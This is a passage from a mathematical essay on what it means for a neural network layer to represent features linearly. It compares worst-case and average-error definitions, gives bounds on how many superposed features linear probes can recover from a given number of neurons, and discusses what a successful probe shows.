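|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.48 |

A flatter line would have larger errors at the two middle values, and a steeper one at the two outer values. The worst-case error of 0.48 is only slightly better than the 0.5 of a constant probe, even though a classifier based on this neuron would be 100% accurate. Accuracy measures which side of the boundary each text falls on, so we can't infer anything about ε from a reported accuracy beyond the fact that the feature is separable on the tested texts.

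The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy network shows how ReLU can reduce a probe's error. In an idealised version, five yes/no features, at most one of which is present at a time, have representation vectors of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. The inner product with the first feature's vector is 1 if that feature is present, 0.31 if one of its two neighbours is, and −0.81 if one of the other two is. The best affine probe for the first feature has a worst-case error of about 0.31. If a neuron instead subtracts 0.31 from the inner product, divides by 0.69 and applies ReLU, it returns exactly 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise, because ReLU sets negative values to 0.

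Averaging the error also makes ReLU-linear representation easier to satisfy. If a feature is present in one text in 1,000, a read-out that always returns 0 for it raises the average error by at most 0.001 compared with a perfect read-out. A set of features can therefore satisfy the definition even if the network has lost one of them entirely. Satisfying ε-linear representation doesn't guarantee a small average error, because the errors accumulate across features. With 10,000 features and an error of just under 0.05 on each, the Euclidean length of the list of errors can approach 0.05 × √10,000 = 5.

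### What the next layer can compute

Hänni and colleagues prefer ε-linear representation because it carries over from one layer to the next. They state that if affine probes recover z₁ and z₂ within ε, an MLP layer with two neurons is enough to make "z₁ AND z₂" and "z₁ OR z₂" recoverable within a new error ε′. The formulas in their proof sketch contain small errors, but one can confirm the result directly and find a value for ε′.

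Let s be the sum of the two probes' outputs. It is within 2ε of z₁ + z₂, so it is close to 0, 1 or 2. One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(s − 1). If s were exactly 0, 1 or 2, the second neuron would output 0, 0 or 1, which is the AND. Subtracting the second output from the first would give 0, 1 or 1, which is the OR. An error in s produces an error at least as small in each result, so both are within 2ε of the correct value. With ε = 0.1, the AND and the OR are correct to within 0.2.

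Hänni and colleagues add that a wider layer can keep the error at ε, and leave the construction to the reader. Taking the smaller of the two probes' outputs, g₁ and g₂, is one solution for the AND. A layer can compute it with three neurons, as

min(g₁, g₂) = ReLU(g₁) − ReLU(−g₁) − ReLU(g₁ − g₂),

and its error is never larger than that of the worse probe. The larger of the two outputs gives the OR in the same way.

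In Hänni and colleagues' example of merely separable features, the activation vector is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The feature z₁ is present when x₁ > 0, and z₂ is present when x₂ > 0. Three neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is above zero exactly when both features are present, so an MLP layer can make the AND of these features linearly separable. This contradicts Hänni and colleagues' claim that no MLP layer makes the AND or the OR linearly separable, which a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), repeats for the AND.

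Their argument does establish the weaker result that no layer can recover the AND with a worst-case error below ½. Two points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer with fixed weights gives them almost the same output when they are close enough, although the correct values of the AND differ by 1.

The stronger claim holds if we change the example so that z₂ is also present when x₂ is exactly 0. A probe that separates the AND must then give a higher output at (0.5, 0), where both features are present, than at (0, 0.5), where z₁ is absent. But the AND is 0 just below the first point and 1 just to the right of the second. Because the output changes continuously across the square, it would also be higher at some point just below the first than at some point just to the right of the second, so the probe can't separate the AND.

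This failure needs points that come arbitrarily close to the boundary. On any finite set of texts there is some gap between the two groups, and a layer can always separate the AND of two separable features. The difficulty is then the size of the weights. For the neuron with the values 0, 0.49, 0.51 and 1, the next layer can compute

ReLU(50(x − 0.49)) − ReLU(50(x − 0.51)),

which is exactly 0 for the two lower values and exactly 1 for the two higher ones. But this works only by magnifying differences fifty times, so if another feature raises the neuron from 0.49 to 0.50, the result jumps from 0 to 0.5. Separable features can support further computation, but with a small gap the result is fragile. A small ε ensures that the gap is wide relative to the variation within each group.

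A network that handles thousands of features can't have separate neurons for every pair, but Hänni and colleagues show how pairs can share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the input features and subtracts 1 before applying ReLU, so it is active only when at least two of its features are present. To read "z₁ AND z₂", a probe averages all the neurons that receive both. These neurons are all at least 1 when both features are present, and mostly 0 otherwise, because few other features are present and most of the neurons do not receive them. The resulting error is below ε on every sufficiently sparse input.

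When each input feature has its own neuron, the construction in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* needs a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸/ε² for m features. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs of features, but it is smaller only when m is large. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the logarithm is natural and ε is 0.1, m must exceed about 400,000. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the limit of very large networks.

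Errors can build up over many layers. If the worst-case error doubles at each layer, as it can in the two-neuron construction, an initial error of 0.01 reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the layers that compute with error-correction layers, which return the features they receive with less interference. This allows a network to imitate a very deep circuit, provided that few features are present at any stage. However, the guarantee is weaker because it holds for all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs instead of for every one.

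*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this way of controlling errors with that of *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, which applies a threshold after every stage. A threshold turns any output on the correct side back into an exact 0 or 1, so small errors never reach the next stage.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) replaces the error bound with the probability that some read-out is wrong, for a fixed input and randomly chosen representation vectors. A final read-out can be wrong only if an earlier gate was wrong or the probe misreads a correct output, so its probability of error is at most the sum of the probabilities of the two. If ten stages each have a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake, the total chance of error is at most 1%. Because this probability is over the choice of vectors, it doesn't measure what fraction of texts a particular trained network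 will get right.

### Average error and a chosen distribution

Experiments on trained models nearly always report averages, and Lee and colleagues proposed a definition in 2026 that fits this practice. They were responding to the looser claim that *some* features have linear representations, which is hard to refute because anyone shown a counterexample can reply that it wasn't one of those features. Their definition therefore applies to one feature at a time. It fixes the model, the location, the feature and the data distribution D, which gives the probability of each input. It also fixes a loss, which is a rule for scoring the probe's output against the correct value, and a tolerance, written here as τ to distinguish it from the ε of recovery.

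The feature is linearly represented in this sense if some affine probe has an expected loss of at most τ over inputs from D. The output can be a single number or a list, so the definition also covers features with several dimensions. Lee and colleagues use a separate condition about interventions to address whether the model uses the representation.

The meaning of the error bound τ depends on the loss. If the loss is 1 for each wrong classification and 0 for each correct one, the expected loss is 1 minus the accuracy, so τ = 0.02 requires an accuracy of at least 98%. Under this bound, the Othello network linearly represents a stone's ownership but not its colour, because only the probes for ownership are that accurate.

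The definition covers the three that Hänni and colleagues compare. Linear separability on a finite set of texts corresponds to the classification loss with τ = 0, if every text has positive probability. Recovery within ε corresponds to a loss that equals 1 whenever the error is ε or more, again with τ = 0. For ReLU-linear representation, the loss applies ReLU to the outputs and measures the length of the error vector.

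Because of this flexibility, a tolerance can be too loose to rule anything out, as ε can. If a feature is present in 1% of texts, a probe that always returns 0 has an accuracy of 99% and a mean absolute error of 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, any layer of any network would count as representing the feature. Changing the distribution so that half the texts have the feature raises the probe's error rate and mean absolute error to 0.5, but the claim is then about the balanced collection rather than ordinary text.

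Markov's inequality limits how often large errors can occur when the average error is small. For a nonnegative quantity and any t > 0, the share of cases in which the quantity is at least t is at most its average divided by t, because those cases alone contribute at least t times their share to the average. A probe with a mean absolute error of 0.01 can therefore have an error of 0.1 or more on up to 10% of inputs, ½ or more on up to 2%, and 1 on up to 1%. An error of ½ is enough to put a yes/no feature on the wrong side of the threshold.

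These limits are attainable. A probe that is exact on 90% of texts and wrong by 0.1 on the rest has a mean absolute error of 0.01. Mean *squared* error is easier to misread, because a value of 0.01 can mean an error of 0.1 on every input (0.1² = 0.01).

For the neuron with the values 0, 0.49, 0.51 and 1, the probe g(x) = x has a worst-case error of 0.49, but its mean absolute error is just 0.0049 if only one text in 100 produces a middle value. That low mean is of little use when a later layer has to use the feature on one of those rare texts. Per-probe averages also don't reflect how errors combine across features. If each of 1,000 probes fails on 1% of texts, an average of ten probes fail on each text.

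If a probe is within ε of a feature on every text in S, its mean absolute error is below ε under every distribution over S. A small mean error under one distribution doesn't guarantee a small mean error under another, unless the two distributions are closely related. To infer from the average alone that the error is below 0.1 on each of 1,000 equally weighted texts, a researcher would need a mean absolute error below 0.0001, because a single text could account for all of the error.

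Worst-case recovery is a poor standard for most experiments with hand-labelled features. One mislabelled text in the test set would make a perfect probe fail, and people often disagree about whether a text is about dogs. A test set can estimate average error over a distribution. Worst-case recovery suits proofs about what later layers can compute, where the features are exact by assumption, and cases where someone may search for inputs that defeat the probe.

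The table compares the definitions for yes/no features.

| Definition | What it quantifies over | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, S)-recovery by any probe (Garg and colleagues) | Every text in S, for one feature | For ε ≤ ½, texts that differ in the feature have different activation vectors. |
| (ε, S)-recovery by linear probes (Garg and colleagues), or ε-linear representation, which allows a constant (Hänni and colleagues) | Every text in S, and every feature in a list | For ε ≤ ½, a threshold at ½ makes no mistakes on S. The next layer can compute ANDs and ORs with a known error. |
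| Linear separability (Hänni and colleagues) | Every pair of one text with the feature and one without | Some threshold makes no mistakes on the set. There is no guarantee about the size of the gap or about stable computation in the next layer. |
| ReLU-linear representation (Hänni and colleagues) | The average over inputs of the combined error for all features | One neuron per feature can rebuild the list of values with a small average error. There is no guarantee for a particular text or a rare feature. |
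| Expected loss within a tolerance (Lee and colleagues) | The average over a distribution, for one model, location, feature and loss | The average loss on further inputs from the same distribution is within the tolerance. Markov's inequality limits how often large losses occur. |

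## Linear representation, linear accessibility and how many features a layer can hold

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", so that a single neuron in the next layer can pick a feature out. Garg and colleagues split this into two claims. *Linear representation* is a claim about the network. There are fixed representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ, one for each feature, such that every text ℓ has the activation vector

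f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ.

If A is the matrix whose columns are these vectors, and z(ℓ) is the list of the text's m feature values, the equation becomes f(ℓ) = Az(ℓ).

*Linear accessibility* means that each feature zᵢ has a probe vector bᵢ whose linear probe (ε, S)-recovers it. If B is the matrix whose columns are the probe vectors, then Bᵀf(ℓ) lists all m probe outputs, and each is close to the corresponding entry of z(ℓ).

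Linear representation requires the listed features to account for the entire activation vector, so leaving one out can make the claim false. Linear accessibility, by contrast, can hold for one feature and fail for another. Suppose a layer of two neurons produces (z, z²), where z is how positive a review is. The probe vector (1, 0) reads z exactly, so z is linearly accessible. But doubling z quadruples the second entry, so the activation vector is not z times a fixed vector, and linear representation fails if z is the only listed feature. It holds if we add z² as a second feature.

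### When linear representation is trivial

Every layer of every network, including an untrained one, linearly represents some list of features, because the neurons' own activations can be the features. The representation vector for neuron i then has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so A is the identity matrix and f(ℓ) = Az(ℓ) holds exactly.

Most of these neuron features may be non-zero on any given text, so the description need not be sparse. Another description is equally trivial but as sparse as possible. It gives every text t its own feature, which is 1 for t and 0 for all other texts, with f(t) as its representation vector. Exactly one feature is non-zero on each text, and the sum always gives the correct activation vector. This description needs as many features as there are texts.

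The hypothesis therefore constrains a network only if it also specifies which features are on the list, how many there are, and how many are non-zero at once. In their version, Peng and colleagues assume a list of M features, of which at most K are non-zero on any text, with K smaller than the number of neurons. They also require that the representation vectors have length 1 and that, for some fixed γ > 0, the vector Av is at least γ times as long as v for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

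Under this condition, two different lists z and z′ with at most K non-zero entries each always give different vectors Az and Az′, because z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries. The neuron description fails the sparsity requirement whenever more than K neurons are active. The description with one feature per text fails the other condition if two texts have activation vectors in almost the same direction, because the difference between their representation vectors is then too short.

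### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of vector with two neurons and two features. The "cat" feature has the representation vector (1, 0), and "happy" has (1, 1). In a happy text about a cat, both features have the value 1, so the neuron activations are (2, 1).

The two representation vectors are 45 degrees apart, so using them as probes gives wrong answers. The inner product of (1, 0) with (2, 1) is 2, although the cat value is 1. For a happy text that doesn't mention cats, the same probe returns 1 instead of 0. The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" give the correct values. On the vector (2, 1), they return 2 − 1 = 1 and 1. Each probe is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector, so the other feature's value doesn't affect its result.

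In general, the output of the probe for feature i is

⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ = z₁⟨bᵢ, a₁⟩ + … + zₘ⟨bᵢ, aₘ⟩.

⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is the entry of BᵀA in row i and column j. The diagonal entry ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ should be close to 1, so that the probe returns the value of feature i at the right scale. Every other entry in the row is *interference*, the amount by which one unit of feature j changes the reading of feature i. If the value of feature j is positive, positive interference makes the reading too high and negative interference makes it too low. In the cat example, BᵀA is the identity matrix.

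*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that Elhage and colleagues instead defined interference by the inner products between different feature directions, which are the off-diagonal entries of AᵀA. By that measure, "cat" and "happy" interfere strongly, with an inner product of 1. The two definitions agree when every feature's probe vector equals its representation vector, as in many toy models.

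The distinction also matters for steering. Adding the cat representation vector (1, 0) to an activation vector raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happy reading. Adding the cat probe vector (1, −1) raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happy reading by 1. Steering with a probe vector can therefore change features the researcher did not intend to change.

### More features than neurons

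Linear representation alone puts no limit on the number of features, because A can have any number of columns. A million features could share one representation vector, although nobody could then tell them apart. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on what a probe or other decoder can recover.

Linear probes cannot recover more than d features exactly from d neurons. Exact recovery of each feature on its own would require BᵀA to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But BᵀA has rank at most d because A has only d rows. Superposition therefore always involves some interference, so the definition must allow an error of up to ε.

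A non-linear decoder doesn't have this limitation. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example that stores the amounts of red, green and blue in two neurons, using three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The vectors add up to zero, so equal amounts of all three colours cancel out, and so a dark red with the amounts (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, ⅔, ⅔) have the same activation vector.

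If at most two of the colours are present, though, the activation vector determines all three amounts. Lists with the same activation vector differ by an equal amount of every colour, so only one of these lists has zero as its smallest entry. A decoder can find it by taking any list that fits the vector and subtracting the smallest entry from all three. For the salmon's activation vector, the result is dark red, the only answer with at most two colours present.

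No set of linear probes can do this. A probe for blue, for example, must be wrong by at least ⅔ on one or more of the three mixtures that contain two colours each at full strength. The three colour vectors add up to zero, and each colour occurs in two of the mixtures, so the mixtures' activation vectors also add up to zero. The probe's three outputs must therefore add up to zero. The correct values add up to 2, because two of the mixtures contain blue, so the outputs fall short by 2 in total and at least one is wrong by ⅔ or more. This layer represents the three colours linearly, but they are not linearly accessible within any useful error.

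### Enough neurons for every sparse combination

The general version of the colour problem comes from *compressed sensing*, the study of how to recover a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries. Garg and colleagues quote its classical result that, for m features with at most k non-zero at once, some constant times k log(m/k) neurons is enough for exact recovery. The decoder is nonlinear. It picks the list of values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation vector.

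Garg and colleagues show that linear probes need many more neurons than non-linear decoders. For feature values between −1 and 1 and a fixed ε, order k² log m neurons are sufficient for linear probes, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary unless ε is very small. These bounds differ mainly by a factor of log k, so the number of neurons needed grows roughly quadratically with k for linear probes and roughly linearly for the best non-linear decoders.

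The proof that k² log m neurons suffice uses random vectors and has four steps.

1. Choose each of the d entries of each representation vector by tossing a coin, and write 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so every vector has length 1. Use the same vector as the feature's probe vector.

2. The inner product of two different vectors is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from zero, the probability that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).

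3. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features. The probability that *any* pair exceeds μ is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs, which is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). This is at most δ if d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

4. Set μ = ε/k. On any text, at most k features are non-zero, and each one changes the reading of another feature by less than ε/k. The total error is less than ε, even if all the interference has the same sign.

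Suppose there are a million features, ten are non-zero at once, and an error of 0.5 is acceptable. Then μ = 0.05, and with δ = 0.01 the formula gives 800 × (27.6 + 4.6), or about 25,800 neurons. That is almost 39 features per neuron. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 645,000 neurons, which is hardly better than using one neuron per feature and removing interference altogether.

The total number of features affects the required width much less than the number that are non-zero at once. With an error ε of 0.5 and 10 non-zero features, squaring the total from a million to a trillion raises the requirement from 25,800 neurons to only 47,900. Doubling the number of non-zero features to 20, with the total still at a million, raises it to about 103,000. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a typical width in current models, and the same ε, the formula allows more than 200 billion features when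 three are non-zero at once, about 890,000 when four are, and only 2,800 when five are, which is fewer than the number of neurons.

The proof shows that these figures are sufficient, but they are not the minimum. Suitable vectors exist if a random choice has any chance above zero of succeeding, so δ can be just under 1, which alone reduces 25,800 to about 22,100. Random vectors are also not the best possible arrangement. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Welch–Rankin bound, under which some pair among m unit vectors in d dimensions must have an inner product of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) in absolute value. For a million vectors and 4,096 neurons, this lower bound is about 0.016, whereas the random construction only guarantees that no pair exceeds about 0.125.

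### Why linear probes cannot do much better

Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound by working with the matrix BᵀA. Showing that a large set of representation vectors must contain some that point in similar directions would not be enough. As the cat example shows, similar representation vectors do not interfere if each is at right angles to the other feature's probe vector.

Suppose the probes succeed within ε. If a row of BᵀA had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value, at least k of them would have the same sign. A text in which exactly k features with same-sign entries had the value 1 would change the reading by more than ε, so no row can contain 2k such entries. The rest of the proof shows that when the layer is too narrow, some row must contain 2k such entries, which is a contradiction.

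The first tool is a theorem Noga Alon published in 2003. If a square matrix with n rows has only ones on its diagonal, and every other entry is smaller than μ, then its rank is at least of order log n/(μ² log(1/μ)), provided that μ is between 1/√n and ½. The identity matrix has full rank, and the theorem limits how much the rank can fall when its zeros become small non-zero numbers. Once its rows are rescaled, BᵀA has ones on the diagonal, but its rank is at most d, so if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k.

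One large entry is not enough, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to parts of the matrix. They keep only the rows and columns for any r features. This smaller matrix still has rank at most d, so it must also contain a large off-diagonal entry. Every group of r features therefore contains at least one interfering pair.

The second tool is Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points joined by lines. Let each feature be a point, and join two features if they interfere by more than ε/k. If every group of r points contains a joined pair, then by Turán's theorem there are at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Garg and colleagues choose r = m/(4k + 1), which makes this bound exactly 2km. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of BᵀA, and the matrix has m rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries, which gives the contradiction required for the proof.

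With a million features and k = 10, r is about 24,400. If the layer is too narrow, every group of 24,400 features contains an interfering pair. There are then at least 20 million interfering pairs, and some probe has large interference from at least 20 features. We can't calculate from the proof how many neurons count as "too narrow" here, because Garg and colleagues do not give a value for the constant in Alon's theorem.

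### Typical combinations of features

The required number of neurons grows quadratically with k because the probes have to work on every sparse combination, including the one where the k worst features for a given probe are all present and shift its reading in the same direction. On most combinations, positive and negative interference partly cancel. With random vectors, each interfering feature changes a reading by about 1/√d, and k of them together typically change it by about √(k/d), compared with k/√d when their effects all have the same sign. For ten features and 4,096 neurons, the typical change is about 0.05.

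Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this observation into a bound. He fixes a set of at most k active features and then draws all the representation vectors at random. If the activation vector contains no noise, all m readings are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For a million features, k = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, about 1,530 neurons are enough, compared with 25,800 if the probes must succeed on every combination. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 38,200 instead of 645,000. The probes are the same as before, and only the inputs on which they must succeed have changed.

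| Inputs on which recovery must succeed | Decoder | Neurons for m features, at most k non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every k-sparse input | Smallest sum of absolute values | Order k log(m/k) suffice |
| Every k-sparse input | Linear probes | Order k² log m suffice; order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| A fixed set of k features, with high probability over random vectors | Linear probes | Order k log m suffice |

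Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials for each setting. He compared the failure rates with an estimate that treats interference as normally distributed, and the two converged as failures became rare.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by instead fixing the number of neurons and working out how many features can be active at once. In their model, every feature is 0 or 1, and a read-out with ReLU only has to identify which features are present. If the representation vectors are random, it can correctly identify every combination of up to about √(d/log m) active features. When the active features are chosen at random, it usually succeeds with up to about d/log m of them, provided the representation vectors are suitably spread out. For a million features and 4,096 neurons, these numbers are about 17 and 300 active features,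 ignoring constants.

*The Ball and the Box* shows that the number of neurons needed depends even on what "usually correct" means. It considers a layer that reads the AND of every pair of features directly from a vector in which k of m features are present. Suppose that k grows much more slowly than m, and that every read-out uses a threshold halfway between the totals for one feature and for two. The layer then needs about 8k ln m neurons for all the outputs to be correct with probability close to 1, and about 16k ln m for the expected number of wrong outputs to be close to zero. The second number is larger because each feature is involved in thousands of ANDs, so one unlucky reading can make many of them wrong at once. This is rare, but it raises the average number of errors considerably. With the best choice of threshold, the numbers fall to 2k ln m and 4k ln m.

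The probability in Vompa's formula is over the random choice of representation vectors. For each set of ten features, at most 1% of the choices fail, so on average a choice fails on at most 1% of all sets. A million features have about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten, so 1% is still about 3 × 10⁵¹ sets. The guarantee is useful only if the texts people write rarely produce one of the sets that fail.

That is not obvious, since neither the features of a text nor the vectors of a trained network are random. Vompa cites evidence that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. When both are present, their interference helps, because each strengthens the reading of the other. But a probe for "Christmas" may return too high a value on a text about an ordinary day in December, and a lower value than usual on a text about "Christmas in July", because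 the "December" feature is absent.

We can compare these bounds with the sizes that researchers use in practice. The largest SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents, with 128 active at a time, for models whose activation vectors have 3,072 or 4,096 entries. If we treat the latents as features and set ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a layer would need 3.7 million neurons by the worst-case formula and about 17,500 by Vompa's. Both are far more than these models have. For non-linear decoding, k ln(m/k) is about 890 before multiplying by the unknown constant.

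At these sizes, neither formula can guarantee that linear probes would recover the features. Linear probes may still work on these models, because both formulas give sufficient numbers and allow all 128 values to be as large as 1. If most of the active values are small, there is much less interference.

### How far apart a feature's two vectors can be

In the cat example, the two vectors for "cat" are 45 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues prove that this angle can be almost 90 degrees for every feature at once, while all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction.

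The construction starts from m + 2 nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b*. Feature i has representation vector aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and probe vector bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*, where λ is a fixed number. When we multiply out ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, every term is close to zero except ⟨cᵢ, cᵢ⟩ = 1, which appears only if i = j. BᵀA is therefore close to the identity matrix, so the probes work.

For λ = 3, each vector has length about √10. The cosine similarity between a feature's representation vector and its own probe vector is about 1/10, so they are about 84 degrees apart. The cosine similarity between the representation vectors of two different features is about 9/10, so they are about 26 degrees apart. The same is true of the probe vectors of two different features.

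The two added components don't affect the readings. The activation vector has a large component along a*, equal to λ times the sum of the feature values, but the probes are almost orthogonal to a*. The probes have a large component along b*, but the activation vectors hardly vary in that direction. The construction still needs only order k² log m neurons, but with a larger constant. The total error can reach k(1 + λ)²μ, so for λ = 3 the inner products of the original vectors must be 16 times smaller than before, and the formula gives 256 times as many neurons.

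Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out such arrangements. The inner product of aᵢ and bᵢ must exceed 1 − ε for the probe to work. If neither vector is longer than γ, the cosine of the angle between them is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, they are at most 26 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between two different representation vectors is then at most

εγ²/(1 − ε)² + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴),

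which for the same numbers is 0.56, so they are at least 56 degrees apart. (Garg and colleagues print 1 − ε instead of (1 − ε)² in the first term, but their argument yields the square.) As ε approaches 0 with γ = 1, each feature's two vectors become equal and different features become orthogonal. The familiar picture of one direction per feature, at right angles to the others, therefore depends on an assumption about length.

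Short probe vectors have a practical advantage because they limit how much the reading can change when something outside the list of features shifts the activation vector. A small shift can change the reading by up to the size of the shift times the length of the probe vector. For example, if "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 0.1), the exact cat probe is (1, −10), and a disturbance of 0.05 in the second neuron changes its reading by 0.5.

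An SAE latent's encoder vector works like a probe vector, and its decoder vector works like a representation vector. Garg and colleagues report that researchers had been unsure which set of weights contains the "true" feature vectors. Under linear representation, a feature has a vector of each kind, so a good latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. The encoder vector is the natural choice for detecting a feature, and the decoder vector is the natural choice for steering. Two latents with similar decoder vectors can still measure different things. In the construction with λ = 3, every pair of representation vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet each probe measures a different feature.

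### Adding a constant or an activation function

A neuron in the next layer adds a constant to its inner product and applies a non-linear function. In the idealised pentagon of five features, this reduced the worst-case error from 0.31 to zero. It can also reduce the average error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* considers two sparse features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, they almost never occur together, so a ReLU read-out explains almost all of the variance of both, while a linear read-out can explain only half of it.

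This advantage does not change how the required number of neurons grows with k. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) still holds if the features are all 0 or 1, k is less than √m, and each feature only has to be linearly separable. In the pentagon, the inner product alone separates the texts with a feature from those without it, so ReLU improves the reading but does not make a new distinction possible.

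The proof is almost the same as before. Rescale each probe so that its own feature raises the reading by exactly 1. The threshold for "present" must then lie between 0, the reading when no features are present, and 1, the reading when only this feature is. If the layer is too narrow, some probe has 2k interfering features that each change its reading by more than 1/(k − 1), and at least k of the changes have the same sign. If those k are positive, the features together push the reading above 1 when the probe's own feature is absent. If they are negative, k − 1 of them push the reading below 0 when it is present. The probe makes a mistake either way. (Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case.)

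Applying an increasing activation function or adding a constant can't correct such a mistake, because neither reverses the order of two readings. More powerful decoders succeed because they use the estimate for one feature to correct the estimates for others. For example, *matching pursuit* finds the feature with the strongest reading and subtracts its contribution from the activation vector. It then looks for the next feature in what is left, where the first no longer interferes.

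Vompa concludes that a standard SAE has the same limits as linear probes, because its encoder makes a single pass with an increasing activation function. He points to a proof that transformers can perform iterative decoding of this kind over several layers. A language model could therefore store features more densely than a standard SAE can read them. Whether trained models do this is an empirical question, but a failed linear probe would not show that the layer lacks the feature.

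### Real activations and later layers

These theorems all assume that f(ℓ) = Az(ℓ) holds exactly or up to random noise. Vompa allows independent noise in every neuron and finds that the noise must shrink in proportion to 1/√(log m) as the number of features grows. Systematic departures from linearity are harder to handle because they may not average out across neurons.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) identifies a possible departure of this kind. Linearity requires that scaling a feature's value scales its contribution to the activation vector by the same factor, which is natural for a feature that measures how strongly something is present. But some directions in trained models seem to hold values such as coordinates. For instance, earlier work found that a linear projection of a language model's activations gives the locations of cities. A longitude of 0 does not mean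 that longitude is absent, and a city at 40 degrees east need not add twice the vector of a city at 20 degrees. A linear probe could still read the longitude, and the feature would then be linearly accessible but not linearly represented. Garg and colleagues leave open how many such features a layer could hold.

The theorems also concern storing features in one layer, but the next layer has to compute with those features. A layer of d neurons takes only d inner products, so it cannot read more than d features separately. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a lower bound from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of tasks, such as taking the AND of many pairs of features, a network needs at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ outputs. The number of new features a layer can compute therefore grows at most roughly as d², while the number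 it can store grows exponentially with d when k is fixed.

Known constructions come close to this limit only if they clean up their outputs. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the approximately linear read-outs of Hänni and colleagues support circuits with a width of about d^(3/2), and cleaning up the outputs with a threshold after every stage raises this to nearly d². For 4,096 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, these widths correspond to about 260,000 and 17 million features per layer.

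## What a successful probe shows

When a probe recovers a feature from a layer, researchers often infer that the network represents that feature. This inference requires that the probe did not succeed by chance or by doing the computation itself. It also requires that the label matches the property the activations track, that the network uses that property, and that the result holds beyond the tested texts.

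### Fitting by chance

An affine probe on a layer of *d* neurons has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers, which are the *d* entries of the probe vector and the constant. Every training text gives one linear equation for these numbers. If there are at most *d* + 1 texts and their activation vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution whatever the feature's values are. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, any feature can be recovered exactly on 4,097 such texts by some affine probe, even if a researcher chose the feature's values by tossing coins.

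Classification is easier still, because the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the ways of labelling n points in general position so that a flat boundary separates the two labels. The number is

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

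When n = 2(d + 1), the formula implies that exactly half of all labellings are linearly separable. With 4,096 neurons, labels assigned to 8,194 texts by coin toss are therefore linearly separable with probability ½. The probability falls sharply around this number, from almost 1 for 7,500 texts to almost 0 for 9,000.

High accuracy on the training texts is uninformative unless the texts greatly outnumber the neurons. Researchers avoid this problem by testing the probe on texts outside the training set, where a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss is right about half the time. But held-out texts can still resemble the training texts too closely. In tests of a probe for parts of speech, for example, most of the words in the new sentences also occur in the training set. A probe that has memorised each word's usual part of speech will do well without using any information about grammar.

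### When the probe does the computation

A powerful probe can succeed on new texts even if the layer has computed nothing of interest. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023) gives the extreme example of using GPT-3, a large language model, as a probe on token embeddings. The embeddings determine the text, so this probe could learn to detect almost any property of the text, even one that the probed network doesn't represent.

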